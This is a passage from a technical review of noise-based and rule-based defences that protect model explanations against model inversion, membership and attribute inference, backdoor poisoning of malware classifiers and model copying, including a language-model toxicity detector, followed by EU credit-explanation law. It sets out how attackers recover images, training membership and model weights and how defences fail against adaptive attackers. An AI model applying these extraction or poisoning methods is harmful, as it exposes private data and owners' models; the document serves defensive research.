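The most developed noise defence for heatmaps protects the submitted image, not the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, showed that an attacker can reconstruct a private image more accurately from a prediction and a heatmap than from the prediction alone. The attacker trains a network on other images to turn predictions and heatmaps back into pictures, then applies it to a shared, leaked or stolen heatmap. The heatmap helps because its scores follow the layout of the features in the original image.

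Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* that explanations made model inversion attacks 2.4 times as successful by one measure, transferable classification accuracy, which is how often a classifier recognises the right subject in the reconstructed images. With heatmaps, the reconstructed faces also showed details such as expressions and accessories.

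Their defence, GNIME, learns what noise to add. The owner trains two networks in alternation:

1. An inversion network receives the target's prediction and the altered heatmap, and learns to reconstruct the original image.
2. A noise generator learns to alter the heatmap so that the inversion network fails. A second training objective penalises large changes to the heatmap.

Each network improves by training against the other. After training, the owner uses the noise generator to alter every heatmap before release. Jeong and colleagues tested this on gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP. On face-recognition models, GNIME reduced transferable classification accuracy by up to 84.8%. They describe the changes to the heatmaps as imperceptible and report that the altered maps still work as explanations. However, a map's scores can change without a visible difference, so anyone calculating with the scores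 needs a stricter test than a visual comparison.

GNIME also allows for some adaptation by the attacker, since the inversion network trains on altered heatmaps. This makes it a stricter test than running an existing attack on noisy heatmaps without retraining it. An attacker with a better inversion network or more training images might still succeed. The owner also can't stop attackers from producing their own heatmaps, which Zhao and colleagues found can improve reconstruction even when the target model releases none.

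Multiplying heatmap scores by independent random factors would probably protect photographs less well than GNIME at the same noise level. An inversion network can learn to average neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the independent noise. Multiplicative noise also leaves the subject's outline intact if the background scores are zero. GNIME can concentrate its changes on the parts of the heatmap that the inversion network relies on most.

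The same small changes would probably do little to stop someone from copying the model. Jeong and colleagues designed GNIME to prevent image reconstruction. An attacker using MEGEX to copy a model needs a gradient that points in roughly the right direction, and if GNIME's changes are 5% as long as the gradient, the direction is off by at most 3°.

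## Noise calibrated to a particular leak: XRand, DeepLeak and attribute inference

GNIME's changes to a heatmap can be small because the owner trains them against one attack, the reconstruction of a photograph. Other defences also start from a particular leak instead of a noise level. A bank that picks σ = 0.5 sets how wrong its scores will be, and must then work out what that hides. It could instead decide what an outsider must not learn, and calculate the noise from that.

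### Local differential privacy and its budget

The strictest way to set such a target is local differential privacy. It requires that any answer the bank releases would have been almost as likely if the secret had been different. If M is the random procedure that turns a secret into an answer, then for any two secrets a and b and any answer r,

Pr[M(a) = r] ≤ e^B · Pr[M(b) = r]

B is the privacy parameter, usually called the privacy budget. Most papers write it as ε, but ε already stands for a random draw in the credit model. Local differential privacy hides the value itself before it leaves the owner, whereas ordinary differential privacy protects the records in a dataset.

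Suppose the bank wants to hide which of its four features counted most. It could name the true one with probability 47.5% and each of the other three with probability 17.5%. Any given answer is then at most about 2.7 times as likely when one feature is the true one as when another is. Since e¹ is about 2.7, the budget B is 1. With m other features, the bank names the true one with probability e^B/(e^B + m).

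Each new answer weakens the guarantee. Two answers that both name income are 7.4 times as likely if income is the main feature as if savings is, and ten such answers are about 22,000 times as likely. After 100 answers, the attacker would see income named about 48 times and each of the other features about 17 times.

Hiding the sizes of the scores takes much more noise. If a score can be anything from 0 to 4, the standard method adds Laplace noise with a scale of 4/B. At a budget of 1, which covers only one feature in one answer, this noise has a standard deviation of 5.7, more than the largest possible score. The score for income then falls below the score for savings in 38% of answers.

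Multiplicative noise can't meet the definition at any noise level. A score of 0 always comes out as 0 and a score of 4 never does, so no value of B satisfies the definition. Even for two different positive scores, Gaussian and log-normal factors can make an answer arbitrarily more likely under one score than under the other.

### How XRand hides the most important features

*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022; presented at AAAI 2023) largely avoids this drawback by protecting only the identity of the most important features. Its example is an online service that checks files for malware, returns a label and a SHAP explanation, and trains its classifier partly on files that users submit. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants misleading files in the training data so that the classifier later lets certain malware through. The attacker needs only a short list of the features that the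 classifier associates most strongly with harmless software, rather than a copy of the model, and the explanations reveal those features.

The owner first ranks the features by their SHAP scores, summed over its own data. For each of the top k features, it then randomly chooses whether to keep the feature in place or swap it with one of the τ features ranked just below the top k. A swap is less likely if it would make the explanations describe the model less accurately.

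When a user submits a file, the owner computes the exact explanation and adjusts the scores so that the swapped features appear in their new order. Many adjustments would do this, so the owner looks for a small one that still lets the explanation predict the model's output well for similar files.

If all swaps do equal damage, a top feature keeps its place with probability e^b/(e^b + τ), as in the four-feature example, where b is the budget for that feature. The budgets for the k features add up to the total. The table uses k = 10 and τ = 50, the settings for one of the classifiers in the experiments, with the total split equally among the features.

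| Total budget | Budget per feature | Chance that a top-ten feature keeps its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 2 | 13% |

If some swaps do more damage than others, the chances are lower still. XRand therefore moves most of the top ten features even with a total budget of 20, which may be why it worked over a wide range of budgets.

Repeated queries don't use up the budget, because the owner draws the swaps once and keeps them permanently. A user who resends the same file sees the same false order each time. This resembles giving each credit feature a permanent noise factor, and it has a similar weakness. The service in the example returns only a label with its explanation, but if it also returned the classifier's exact output, users could compute their own SHAP scores and find the true order.

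### The malware experiments

Nguyen and colleagues ran an existing backdoor attack against four classifiers. Attack success is the share of malware the classifier misses after the attack, counting only samples it would otherwise have caught. The table gives the results when the attacker supplied 1% of the training data.

| Classifier | Files | Features | Budget | Attack success with XRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
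| LightGBM (decision trees) | Windows programs | 2,351 | 1 | 10.2% |
| EmberNN (neural network) | Windows programs | 2,351 | 10 | 5.3% |
| Random forest | PDF documents | 135 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | Android apps | 545,333 | 10 | 7% |

Without the defence, the attack on LightGBM succeeded 77.8% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who knew about the swaps and adjusted to them. The formal guarantee limits what such an attacker could learn from the ranking, but it doesn't give the attack's success rate.

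They measured faithfulness with a version of the deletion test on 20,000 files, erasing the 20% of features with the highest scores and recording how much the model's output changed. At budgets of 1 and 10, the altered explanations did about as well as the exact ones.

This test is too coarse to show much about the swaps. One-fifth of 2,351 features is about 470, while XRand swaps features within roughly the top 60. If XRand swaps the features ranked fifth and fortieth, the test will usually still erase both. A user who reads only the first few reasons would notice the swap much more.

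The defence also doesn't change most of the scores that an attacker could use to copy a model. Features ranked below k + τ keep their exact scores, and these make up about 2,290 of the 2,351 features in the Windows data. The Android classifier is linear, so an attacker who could vary its inputs could in principle divide exact scores by distances and recover nearly all of its weights.

### How DeepLeak chooses its noise

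A bank may worry more about the privacy of the customers whose records trained its model than about the model itself. Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. It can work because models often fit their training records more closely than new ones, which leaves slight differences between the explanations for the two.

*DeepLeak* tests defences against this attack on 15 explanation methods, but only five of them receive noise on their scores. The other ten have adjustable settings, such as the number of segments into which SHAP or LIME divides an image, and the owner changes those instead. The remaining five, which include simple gradient maps, get the clipping, masking and Gaussian noise. Applied to the credit model, with limits chosen for illustration, the steps look like this:

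| | Income | Savings | Years in job | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After clipping at 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After setting scores below 1.5 to 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After adding noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Clipping hides unusually large scores, which can mark out a training record, and masking removes faint but consistent traces.

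As printed, the algorithm's masking step sets every score below the threshold to zero, including large negative ones. A credit explanation would then omit the reasons that counted against a declined applicant. The description mentions masking only weak scores, so the software may compare absolute values instead.

The owner finds the settings by trial and error. Each trial tests a noise level, clipping limits and a masking threshold by running the membership attack on the altered explanations and measuring their usefulness. After about 20 trials, the owner keeps the settings that best balance resistance to the attack with usefulness. This provides no formal guarantee, and the quality of the result depends on the strength of the attack used in the search.

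### What DeepLeak's results measure

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic-sign images in GTSRB. Leakage is the percentage of training images that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. Random guessing would identify 0.1%. The table shows some results on CIFAR-10.

| Explanation method | Defence | Leakage before | Leakage after | Change in sensitivity |
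|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | New settings | 4.88% | 0.34% | +0.35% |
| SHAP | New settings | 5.04% | 0.00% | −0.97% |
| LIME | New settings | 10.26% | 0.12% | −3.72% |
| Gradient map | Clipping, masking, noise | 5.24% | 0.06% | −51.06% |
| Deconvolution | Clipping, masking, noise | 16.08% | 0.18% | −30.93% |

*DeepLeak* reports an overall reduction in leakage of 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. Its detailed results are slightly better, with a smallest reduction of about 54% and leakage sometimes falling to zero.

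The 3.3% figure is an average over only the cases where explanations became less useful by the paper's measure. This happened in eight of the 45 combinations of method and dataset, and the largest loss was 8.4%. In nearly all the others, the explanations supposedly became more useful.

*DeepLeak* measures usefulness by sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes very slightly. It treats lower sensitivity as higher usefulness. Stability is desirable, but it does not make an explanation faithful. If a bank gave every applicant the same four scores, its explanations would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

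In a separate test on gradient maps of traffic signs, masking alone cut leakage from 5.48% to zero but raised sensitivity by 114%. Noise alone cut leakage to 0.13% and lowered sensitivity by 88%. *DeepLeak* attributes such falls in sensitivity to the noise obscuring small changes in the input, so the explanations may look more stable only because they contain less information about the image. The fall is still hard to interpret, because adding independent noise to two explanations would normally make them differ more.

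The researchers trained the attack on explanations from a model of their own, some for images in that model's training set and some for other images. When both groups came from the same kind of data, the attack identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of training images, depending on the explanation method. It became much stronger when the other images came from a different source, so it may have been partly detecting the difference between sources rather than whether an image was in the training set.

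The search runs the attack on altered explanations, but the paper doesn't say whether the attacker retrained on them, as GNIME's simulated attacker does. It also doesn't test an attacker who averages repeated answers. If the noise is redrawn for each answer, averaging would remove it and leave the clipped and masked scores.

### Guessing a person's sex or race from an explanation

An explanation can also reveal something about the person it describes. Allana and colleagues tested an attribute inference attack in which the attacker doesn't see the target person's data but trains a classifier on explanations of people whose characteristics are known.

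For example, suppose a model gives a weight of 0.2 to a yes-or-no feature that half of all applicants have. The exact score is 0.1 for people with the feature and −0.1 for everyone else, so the sign reveals whether someone has it. Removing the feature from the model may not be enough to prevent the attack, because the study that introduced it found that it still worked when the training data left out the sensitive characteristic.

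Allana and colleagues added Laplace or Gaussian noise to explanations from four methods. They either chose the size of the noise at random or calculated it for a differential privacy budget of 1. They used data on census incomes, Taiwanese credit defaults, criminal reoffending and hospital readmissions. The table shows how much the best type of noise reduced the attacker's success at guessing a person's sex in the census and credit datasets.

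| Explanation method | Census incomes | Credit defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49.47% | 7.32% |
| SmoothGrad | 43.95% | 9.6% |
| SHAP | 48.78% | 12.78% |
| LIME | 47.77% | 1.8% |

Noise could not reduce the attacker's success as much on the credit explanations because the attack was already close to random guessing there. Across all four datasets, noise reduced the attacker's success in 119 of 128 tests. In the other nine, it rose by less than 4%.

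Changing the model instead of the explanations was much less effective. Training on synthetic records reduced the attacker's success in 48% of tests, and differentially private training reduced it in 44%. In most of the other tests, the attack became more successful. Allana and colleagues suggest that differential privacy is better suited to defending against membership inference, because it hides whether one record is present, not how a characteristic relates to a score. Adding noise to the explanations also left the model's accuracy unchanged.

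Calculating the noise from a budget brought little benefit. Noise of a randomly chosen size did better in 63% of cases with integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, although calculated noise usually did better with SmoothGrad. Varying the budget below 1 made little difference. It isn't clear whether the attacker's classifier was trained on exact or noisy explanations. If it was trained on exact ones, it might fail simply because noisy explanations differ from its training data.

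Allana and colleagues measured faithfulness in three ways. Two of the measures compare the scores with changes in the output when features are removed, and the third checks whether people with the same explanation get the same prediction. Most results stayed close to those for exact explanations. The exceptions included one removal measure on the census data with random Laplace noise, and the third measure for SmoothGrad on the census and hospital data.

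Additive noise distorts small scores the most, so it could hide a small score for sex without seriously changing the larger scores that matter most for faithfulness. That may explain how noise could defeat the attacker and leave faithfulness almost intact, but it is hard to tell without knowing the sizes of the noise and the scores.

Multiplicative noise would protect much less than additive noise in the yes-or-no example. Additive noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces the attacker's success from 100% to 54%, barely better than guessing. With Gaussian factors at σ = 0.5, the attacker is still right 97.7% of the time. Log-normal factors offer no protection because they keep every sign.

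### Why these gains do not carry over to copying

None of these experiments trained a surrogate on the altered explanations. Protection would probably be weaker against someone who did, because every explanation the bank sends out is relevant to copying the model, while usually only a few are relevant to inferring one person's membership or attributes.

Suppose a customer's income score shifts by 0.2 if the customer was in the training data, and the bank adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One attacker wants to know whether a particular customer was in the training data, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Another attacker wants to know the model's weight on income and uses applications with incomes 2 units above average.

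| Explanations available | Correct guesses about membership | Estimated weight of income |
|---|---|---|
| One | 54% | 2 ± 0.5 |
| 100 of the same application, fresh noise | 84% | 2 ± 0.05 |
| 100 of different applications, noise fixed for each | 54% | 2 ± 0.05 |

The estimated weights do not account for the small shift from membership. In the last row, the first attacker learns nothing about the customer from other people's explanations, but the second attacker can use all of them to estimate the weight. Noise that stays the same for each application can therefore work well against membership inference but hardly slow the copying of a linear model. By DeepLeak's stricter measure, the first attacker would identify only 0.19% of members from one explanation each, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

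Clipping and masking don't close this gap. In the earlier example, they turned the scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 into 3, 2, 0 and 0 before the bank added noise, so averaging would give the attacker the wrong weight for income and no weight for years in job. But the attacker can send applications with income 1 unit above average and years in job 4 units above. Both exact scores are then 2, which clipping and masking leave unchanged, so averaging gives the correct weights of 2 and 0.5.

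Pooling explanations helps an attacker less against a neural network, because fewer explanations apply to each region of inputs. But a drop in membership leakage doesn't show how many queries an attacker would need to copy the network.

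## Correlated noise and withheld reasons as alternatives

An attacker who pools many explanations can average out independent noise. A bank can correlate the noise so that averaging no longer removes it. Alternatively, it can add no noise and give reasons that are true but too narrow to reveal much of the model. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) studied correlated noise as part of a general theory of model copying. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, developed a method for choosing narrow reasons.

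### What noise costs the owner and the attacker

*Model privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2026) presents a framework in which a service answers each query with its model's output plus an error. The attacker collects answers to n queries and fits a copy of the model to them.

The owner's utility loss, U, is the average squared error in the answers that honest users receive. The privacy level is the average squared difference between the attacker's copy and the original model, measured for the hardest model to copy in some family and the attack that does best in that worst case. A high privacy level is good for the owner, but defences can be compared fairly only at the same utility loss, because a service that returned pure noise would be impossible to copy but useless to its customers.

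For example, a bank could add 0.5 to every output or add a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each one. Both have a utility loss of 0.25, so an honest customer's answer is equally inaccurate on average, but the two methods give an attacker very different results.

### How fast the attacker learns

The main results assume that honest users and the attacker draw queries independently from the same distribution, and that the attacker sends all of its queries in one batch. They also assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that random queries can reach every part of that range. The model can have any shape as long as its output changes gradually, which in the simplest case means there is a limit on how steep it can be.

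With independent noise and d features, the copy's squared error then shrinks in proportion to (U/n)^(2/(d+2)). The table works this out for four features.

| Errors in the answers | Squared error of the copy shrinks like | Queries needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Independent | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Correlated, fading slowly | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as many |
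| The same constant every time | It stays near U | No number is enough |

The last row assumes an attacker who estimates each output by averaging the answers to the nearest queries. If the attacker knows that the model is linear, independent noise is an even weaker defence, and halving the squared error takes only twice as many queries. Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing queries more cleverly can't improve the attacker's rate under independent noise unless the noise is very small.

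Independent noise removes one of the attacker's advantages. Real loan outcomes are partly random, so an attacker needs fewer examples to learn from a model's exact answers than from the outcomes themselves. If the noise is as large as the randomness in real outcomes, copying the service takes roughly as many examples as learning from real customers.

Independent noise protects a model even less when the service returns only "approved" or "declined". Wang and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, the copy's error rate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, whether the service returns every label unchanged or flips each one with a fixed probability below one half. If the service instead moves its cut-off, the copy is wrong about as often as the service itself.

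### Errors that survive averaging

Correlated noise can be as large as independent noise in every single answer and still be much harder to average out. Suppose the bank multiplies the income score by factors with σ = 0.5, and the correlation between two factors k answers apart is 1/(1 + k)^0.2. Neighbouring factors then have a correlation of 0.87, and factors a thousand answers apart still have one of 0.25. An attacker who repeats one application and averages the scores would be left with these errors:

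| Answers averaged | Independent factors | Correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 44% |
| 100 | 5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 23% |

Getting the error down to 5% would take about 50 billion answers instead of 100. An applicant who asks once sees no difference.

Wang and colleagues call this long-range dependence. The correlation fades in proportion to k^(−γ), where γ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ means it fades more slowly. Correlation adds a term U·n^(−γ) to the copy's squared error. This term changes the learning rate only if it shrinks more slowly than the error from independent noise. The more features a model has, the more persistent the correlation must be to change the rate. γ has to be below 1/3 with four features and below 1/11 with 20.

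### Misleading a regression

Noise can do more damage if the owner knows how the attacker will fit the copy. Wang and colleagues designed Order Disguise to defend against an attacker who fits polynomials and uses a statistical criterion to choose their order (the highest power of x). The owner collects all the queries and chooses errors that lie on a curve of higher order than the real model. An attacker relying on the criterion mistakes this curve for part of the model and fits it too.

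The defences were tested on the function (2x − 1)², with 20 to 500 queries and a utility loss of 0.25. The attacker recovered the undefended function exactly from 20 queries. Independent noise gave little more protection. By standard regression theory, a quadratic fit to 100 noisy queries should have a squared error of about 0.0075, which is 3% of the utility loss. Long-range noise protected the function better than independent noise but worse than a constant error. Only Order Disguise left the attacker with an error above 0.25, larger than the honest user's.

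The noise in this test was heavy, since a utility loss of 0.25 means a typical error of 0.5 and the exact outputs averaged 0.4 over the inputs used. Few customers would pay for answers this inaccurate, though Wang and colleagues also tested utility losses from 0.01 to 1.

Another of their defences hides which features a model uses, which multiplicative noise can't do. In one simulation, the model ignored 25 of its 40 features, and the attacker sent 50 queries. The owner shifted the answers towards values that the ignored features alone could have produced. The attacker's software, which selects features automatically, then chose more wrong features than under any other defence tested.

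### Misleading a neural network

The neural-network experiment used a hate speech detector, a language model trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The detector gives each comment a probability of being toxic. The attacker sent it 1,000 to 5,000 comments and trained a small neural network on its answers.

Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy with 85% accuracy. At one cent per query, that attack cost $10, while paying people the same rate to label the original training data would cost more than $1,000. An attacker who had only comments from a different dataset needed about $50.

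Randomly swapping the probabilities for "toxic" and "normal" in some answers hardly slowed the attacker. Wang and colleagues instead proposed Misleading Shift, which pushes every answer towards the most common class among the queries. If most comments are normal and the shift is 2 on the log-odds scale, a comment that the detector rates 50% toxic is reported as 12% toxic. The copies trained on these answers had an F1 score close to zero. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the toxic comments and raises few false alarms, so the copies were labelling almost everything normal.

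This also misleads honest users. With a shift of 2, any comment the detector rates between 50% and 88% toxic appears normal.

### When the attacker knows the design

The strongest of these defences depend on the attacker not adjusting to them. An attacker who suspects Misleading Shift can estimate the size of the shift and add it back to the log-odds, which here means adding 2. A few hundred comments labelled by people would give a good estimate and, at the experiment's prices, would cost a few dollars.

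A constant error is just as easy to correct. If the attacker knows that the utility loss is 0.25, the constant must be 0.5 or −0.5, and a few known outcomes could show which it is. In the credit model, adding 0.5 to every output leaves all four weights exact and changes only the intercept. A copy with that intercept would wrongly accept about 9% of applicants if the bank's true cut-off is the average applicant's output. But it would also match every answer the service gives, which is enough for some attackers.

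Long-range noise on the outputs has a similar weakness. If the bank correlates the errors by the order in which applications arrive, and the attacker sends random applications, the errors are unrelated to the features. The attacker can then estimate the weights of a linear model about as fast as under independent noise, and only the intercept stays uncertain for long. The bank can do better if it receives all the queries at once, because it can then give similar errors to similar applications. Attackers can prevent this by sending queries one at a time and demanding immediate answers. Wang and colleagues leave the best defence against such attackers as an open problem.

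Wang and colleagues prove that no noise design can raise the squared error above roughly U for an attacker who averages the answers to nearby queries. Order Disguise produces an error above U only because the polynomial attacker relies on a criterion that the noise can distort. An attacker who fits only polynomials of degree two or lower would keep the squared error at the queried points to 0.25 or less.

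### From predictions to attribution scores

All of these results concern predictions. Applying them to attribution scores would require treating each feature's score as a separate function of the application, and the released score as a noisy value of that function. The exact outputs would also have to stay hidden, since an attacker who has them doesn't need the scores. Finally, the attacker's applications would have to resemble those of honest customers, but the simplest attacks on the credit model use deliberately chosen applications.

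The theorems also assume that every error has the same typical size, whereas errors from multiplicative noise scale with the score. This probably doesn't make independent noise any safer, because errors with mean zero still average out if the scores are bounded, and scores near zero are almost exact. But the precise learning rates would need new proofs.

The protection depends on whether the error is added or multiplied, as well as on its correlation. If the bank adds 0.5 to every income score, applicants with incomes 2 and 3 units above average see scores of 4.5 and 6.5, and an attacker can still get the weight of 2 from the difference. A permanent hidden factor, like the 0.55 in the earlier example, changes the apparent weight, but an attacker who sees exact outputs can still solve for it.

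Slowly changing factors fall between fresh and permanent ones. An attacker with exact outputs can send a few applications in quick succession, while the factors barely change, and solve for the factors approximately. An attacker without outputs can wait between applications. With the correlated factors described above, 100 answers taken a thousand apart leave an error of 19% instead of 37%. The bank also has to use one sequence of factors for all its customers, because an attacker could average out separate sequences by pooling accounts.

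### Giving a true but narrow reason

Zhong and colleagues reject distorted explanations for decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Their method, FaithfulDefense, applies to logical models, which decide by rules. The main type is a decision set, an unordered list of rules that each combine conditions. A bank using a decision set declines any application that satisfies at least one rule.

An explanation is faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant satisfies. It may also contain other conditions that are true of the applicant. If the rule is "income below 5,000", "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" is a faithful explanation. Everyone who fits that description is declined, but the explanation doesn't reveal that older people with the same income are declined too.

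FaithfulDefense adds conditions so that the explanation covers as few past applicants as possible. It works as follows:

1. If the model approves the application, the bank returns the decision without an explanation.
2. If an explanation that the bank has already released also fits this applicant, the bank returns it again.
3. Otherwise, the bank finds a rule that the applicant satisfies and lists the other conditions that are true of them.
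4. It adds up to a set number of these conditions, chosen to rule out as many past applicants as possible, and stores the result for later use.

Suppose a bank declines everyone with savings below 2,000, a rule that covers 200 of its past applicants. A new applicant has savings below 2,000 and also meets three other conditions. The bank may add two of those three conditions.

| Condition | Past applicants left if added first | Left if added second |
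|---|---|---|
| Under two years in job | 60 | (already added) |
| Loan above 10,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Rents a home | 90 | 35 |

The quick version of the method takes the best condition at each step, adding "under two years in job" and then "loan above 10,000". The applicant reads that the bank declines people with low savings, a short time in their job and a large loan. This is true, but it describes only 20 of the 200 people the rule covers.

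Taking the best condition at each step can miss the best combination, but it always rules out at least 63% as many applicants as the best combination would, and it usually takes less than a tenth of a second. A slower version finds the best combination by integer programming, a standard method for problems with yes-or-no choices. When either version needs fewer conditions than the limit allows, the bank can fill the remaining places at random, which narrows the explanation further for new applicants.

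### Testing narrow reasons on credit data

Zhong and colleagues trained rule-based models on three credit datasets: 10,459 records from the credit-scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records and 480 loan applications from the data-science website Kaggle. The models were about as accurate as less interpretable ones. On the FICO data, for example, they were 71.3% accurate, compared with 73% for boosted trees.

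The attacker knew the distribution of each feature but not their joint distribution, and could send 2,000 queries. One strategy sent random applications that no earlier explanation covered. Another used active learning to pick informative ones. The most aggressive strategy changed one feature at a time, as Autolycus does, but here the aim was to break a stated condition. It started with the features that had appeared most often in explanations. The attacker then trained a surrogate model on the responses. The surrogate declined any applicant who matched a released explanation and used a decision tree or an ensemble of trees for everyone else.

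The researchers compared FaithfulDefense with giving the bare rule, adding conditions at random, and giving no explanation. On all three datasets, its explanations covered fewer of the declined applicants than the bare rule or random additions did. On the FICO and German data, the attacker's surrogate also usually made more errors under FaithfulDefense than under those two baselines, even after 2,000 queries. Sometimes it was no more accurate than a surrogate trained without explanations, which is the best result the defence can achieve. The advantage was less clear on the Kaggle data, where the attacker could send four times as many queries as there were records.

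The attacker could use LIME explanations only with the strategy of changing one feature at a time. FaithfulDefense sometimes protected the model as well as LIME or better for the first 1,000 queries, then slightly worse. An attacker can put true explanations straight into the surrogate, but LIME's explanations are sometimes wrong. When Zhong and colleagues used them to predict who would be declined, they wrongly predicted this for 19.78% of the approved applicants in the FICO test data, 15.71% in the German data and 3.33% in the Kaggle data. The figure for FaithfulDefense was zero in all three, as its definition guarantees.

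They did not compare it with noisy SHAP scores. They left SHAP out because a list of scores doesn't tell the applicant how the model combines the features.

Zhong and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough queries can always build a surrogate, even without explanations, and that explanations make the problem worse. They aim only to slow the attacker down.

### Removing the extra conditions

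An attacker could probably learn more from the explanations than the tested surrogates did. In the savings example, the attacker can send three new applications, each breaking a different one of the three stated conditions. If the bank approves the application with higher savings but still declines the other two, the attacker can guess that savings alone matter. The explanation also gives the exact threshold of 2,000, because it has to contain the real rule.

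This doesn't always work, since another rule might decline one of the changed applications. The bank's next explanation could help the attacker spot this, because explanations based on the same rule always share its conditions. The tested attacker already sent such queries when changing one feature at a time, but used the answers to train a surrogate instead of working out individual rules. The published results may therefore overstate the protection against a more careful attacker.

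### Distorted reasons and narrow ones

Both approaches can mislead an applicant. With multiplicative noise at σ = 0.5, about one letter in five gives the wrong main reason. FaithfulDefense never produces a false rule, but in the example two of the three conditions played no part in the decision. The applicant might therefore stay in the same job for another year, apply again and be declined again.

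Zhong and colleagues argue that the bank could split its savings rule into several narrower rules without changing any decision, and that the explanation would then quote one of them in full. The argument is logically correct, but it would justify adding almost any condition. If the method added the applicant's age, as in the income example, the letter would suggest that age counted when it did not. The bank would warn applicants that other reasons may exist, but not that some of the stated conditions are unnecessary.

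The method deliberately gives no advice on how to get a loan next time. Zhong and colleagues say that such advice would reveal which features the model uses, that applicants often can't change those features, and that the law requires explanations but not advice. Their definition of faithfulness is separate from the legal standard for a true reason.

| | Fresh multiplicative noise | Correlated noise | FaithfulDefense |
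|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of one explanation | Scores wrong by a random amount | Scores equally wrong, and in a similar way for many applicants | True, with unnecessary conditions |
| Models | Any model with attribution scores | The same, if the theory carries over from predictions | Decision sets, trees and some additive models |
| Same application repeated | Errors cancel | Errors cancel very slowly | The same explanation comes back |
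| Many different applications | Errors cancel if the model is linear | Depends on the design and on whether outputs are exact | Each new explanation can reveal more of the model |

The credit model could in principle use FaithfulDefense, because Zhong and colleagues show how to convert an additive model into rules. The bank would first divide each feature into ranges and give each range a fixed number of points. With five ranges for each of the three features that count, the bank would have at most 125 combinations to sort into approved and declined. With 20 such features there could be about 95 trillion, although the search can often stop early because the remaining features can't change the decision. The conversion is therefore practical only for models with few features and ranges, and Zhong and colleagues offer no equivalent for neural networks.

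## What the law requires of explanations in credit decisions

Zhong and colleagues say the law requires explanations but not advice. That is roughly true of American law, but EU law may require a lender to tell applicants what would have changed the decision. Neither requires an exact number for every feature. The greater legal risk is that noise changes which reason seems to matter most.

### The explanation owed to a refused customer

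The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to provide this information, and a federal court ruled against D&B in 2019. D&B sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information.

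CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which saw clear signs that D&B's information was wrong. D&B had sent her a score and said that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. That information indicated that her credit standing was very good, but D&B's actual assessment had led to the refusal. An expert advised the court that D&B should disclose the data it used, its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. For the credit model, that would mean disclosing the weights and the exact scores.

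The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what explanation D&B had to give her. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that she can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she must be able to understand which of her data D&B used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. D&B also had to explain how it reached the actual result, not only the favourable one.

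Noise can produce a similar contradiction. Suppose an applicant's exact scores are −4 for income, 2 for savings and 1 for years in job. The total is −1, and the bank refuses everyone with a negative total, which means they are below the average applicant. With fresh Gaussian noise in each letter, the released scores would add up to more than zero, implying approval, in about 23% of such refusal letters at σ = 0.3 and 33% at σ = 0.5.

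A wrong main reason is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the right, which according to the Court is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. Scores that keep the correct order and never contradict the decision are easier to defend, because the judgment doesn't require numbers. But a bank that publishes deliberately wrong numbers would still have to argue that they describe what it "actually applied".

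### Who decides what stays secret

D&B had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally denied access to personal data where access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The authority or court can limit what the applicant sees, but should not withhold all information.

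The bank could therefore show its exact weights to the authority and ask permission to give applicants less. If it quietly adds noise, it balances the competing interests itself, which seems to be what the Court wanted to prevent. The bank's best reply is that the Court also told companies to choose, where possible, ways of communicating that don't infringe anyone's rights. It could present noise as one of these.

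EU law protects a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and one exact explanation can reveal every weight in the credit model. A bank that sends such explanations to thousands of applicants might struggle to claim that its weights are still secret. This concern justifies leaving the scores out of explanations as much as it justifies adding noise to them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

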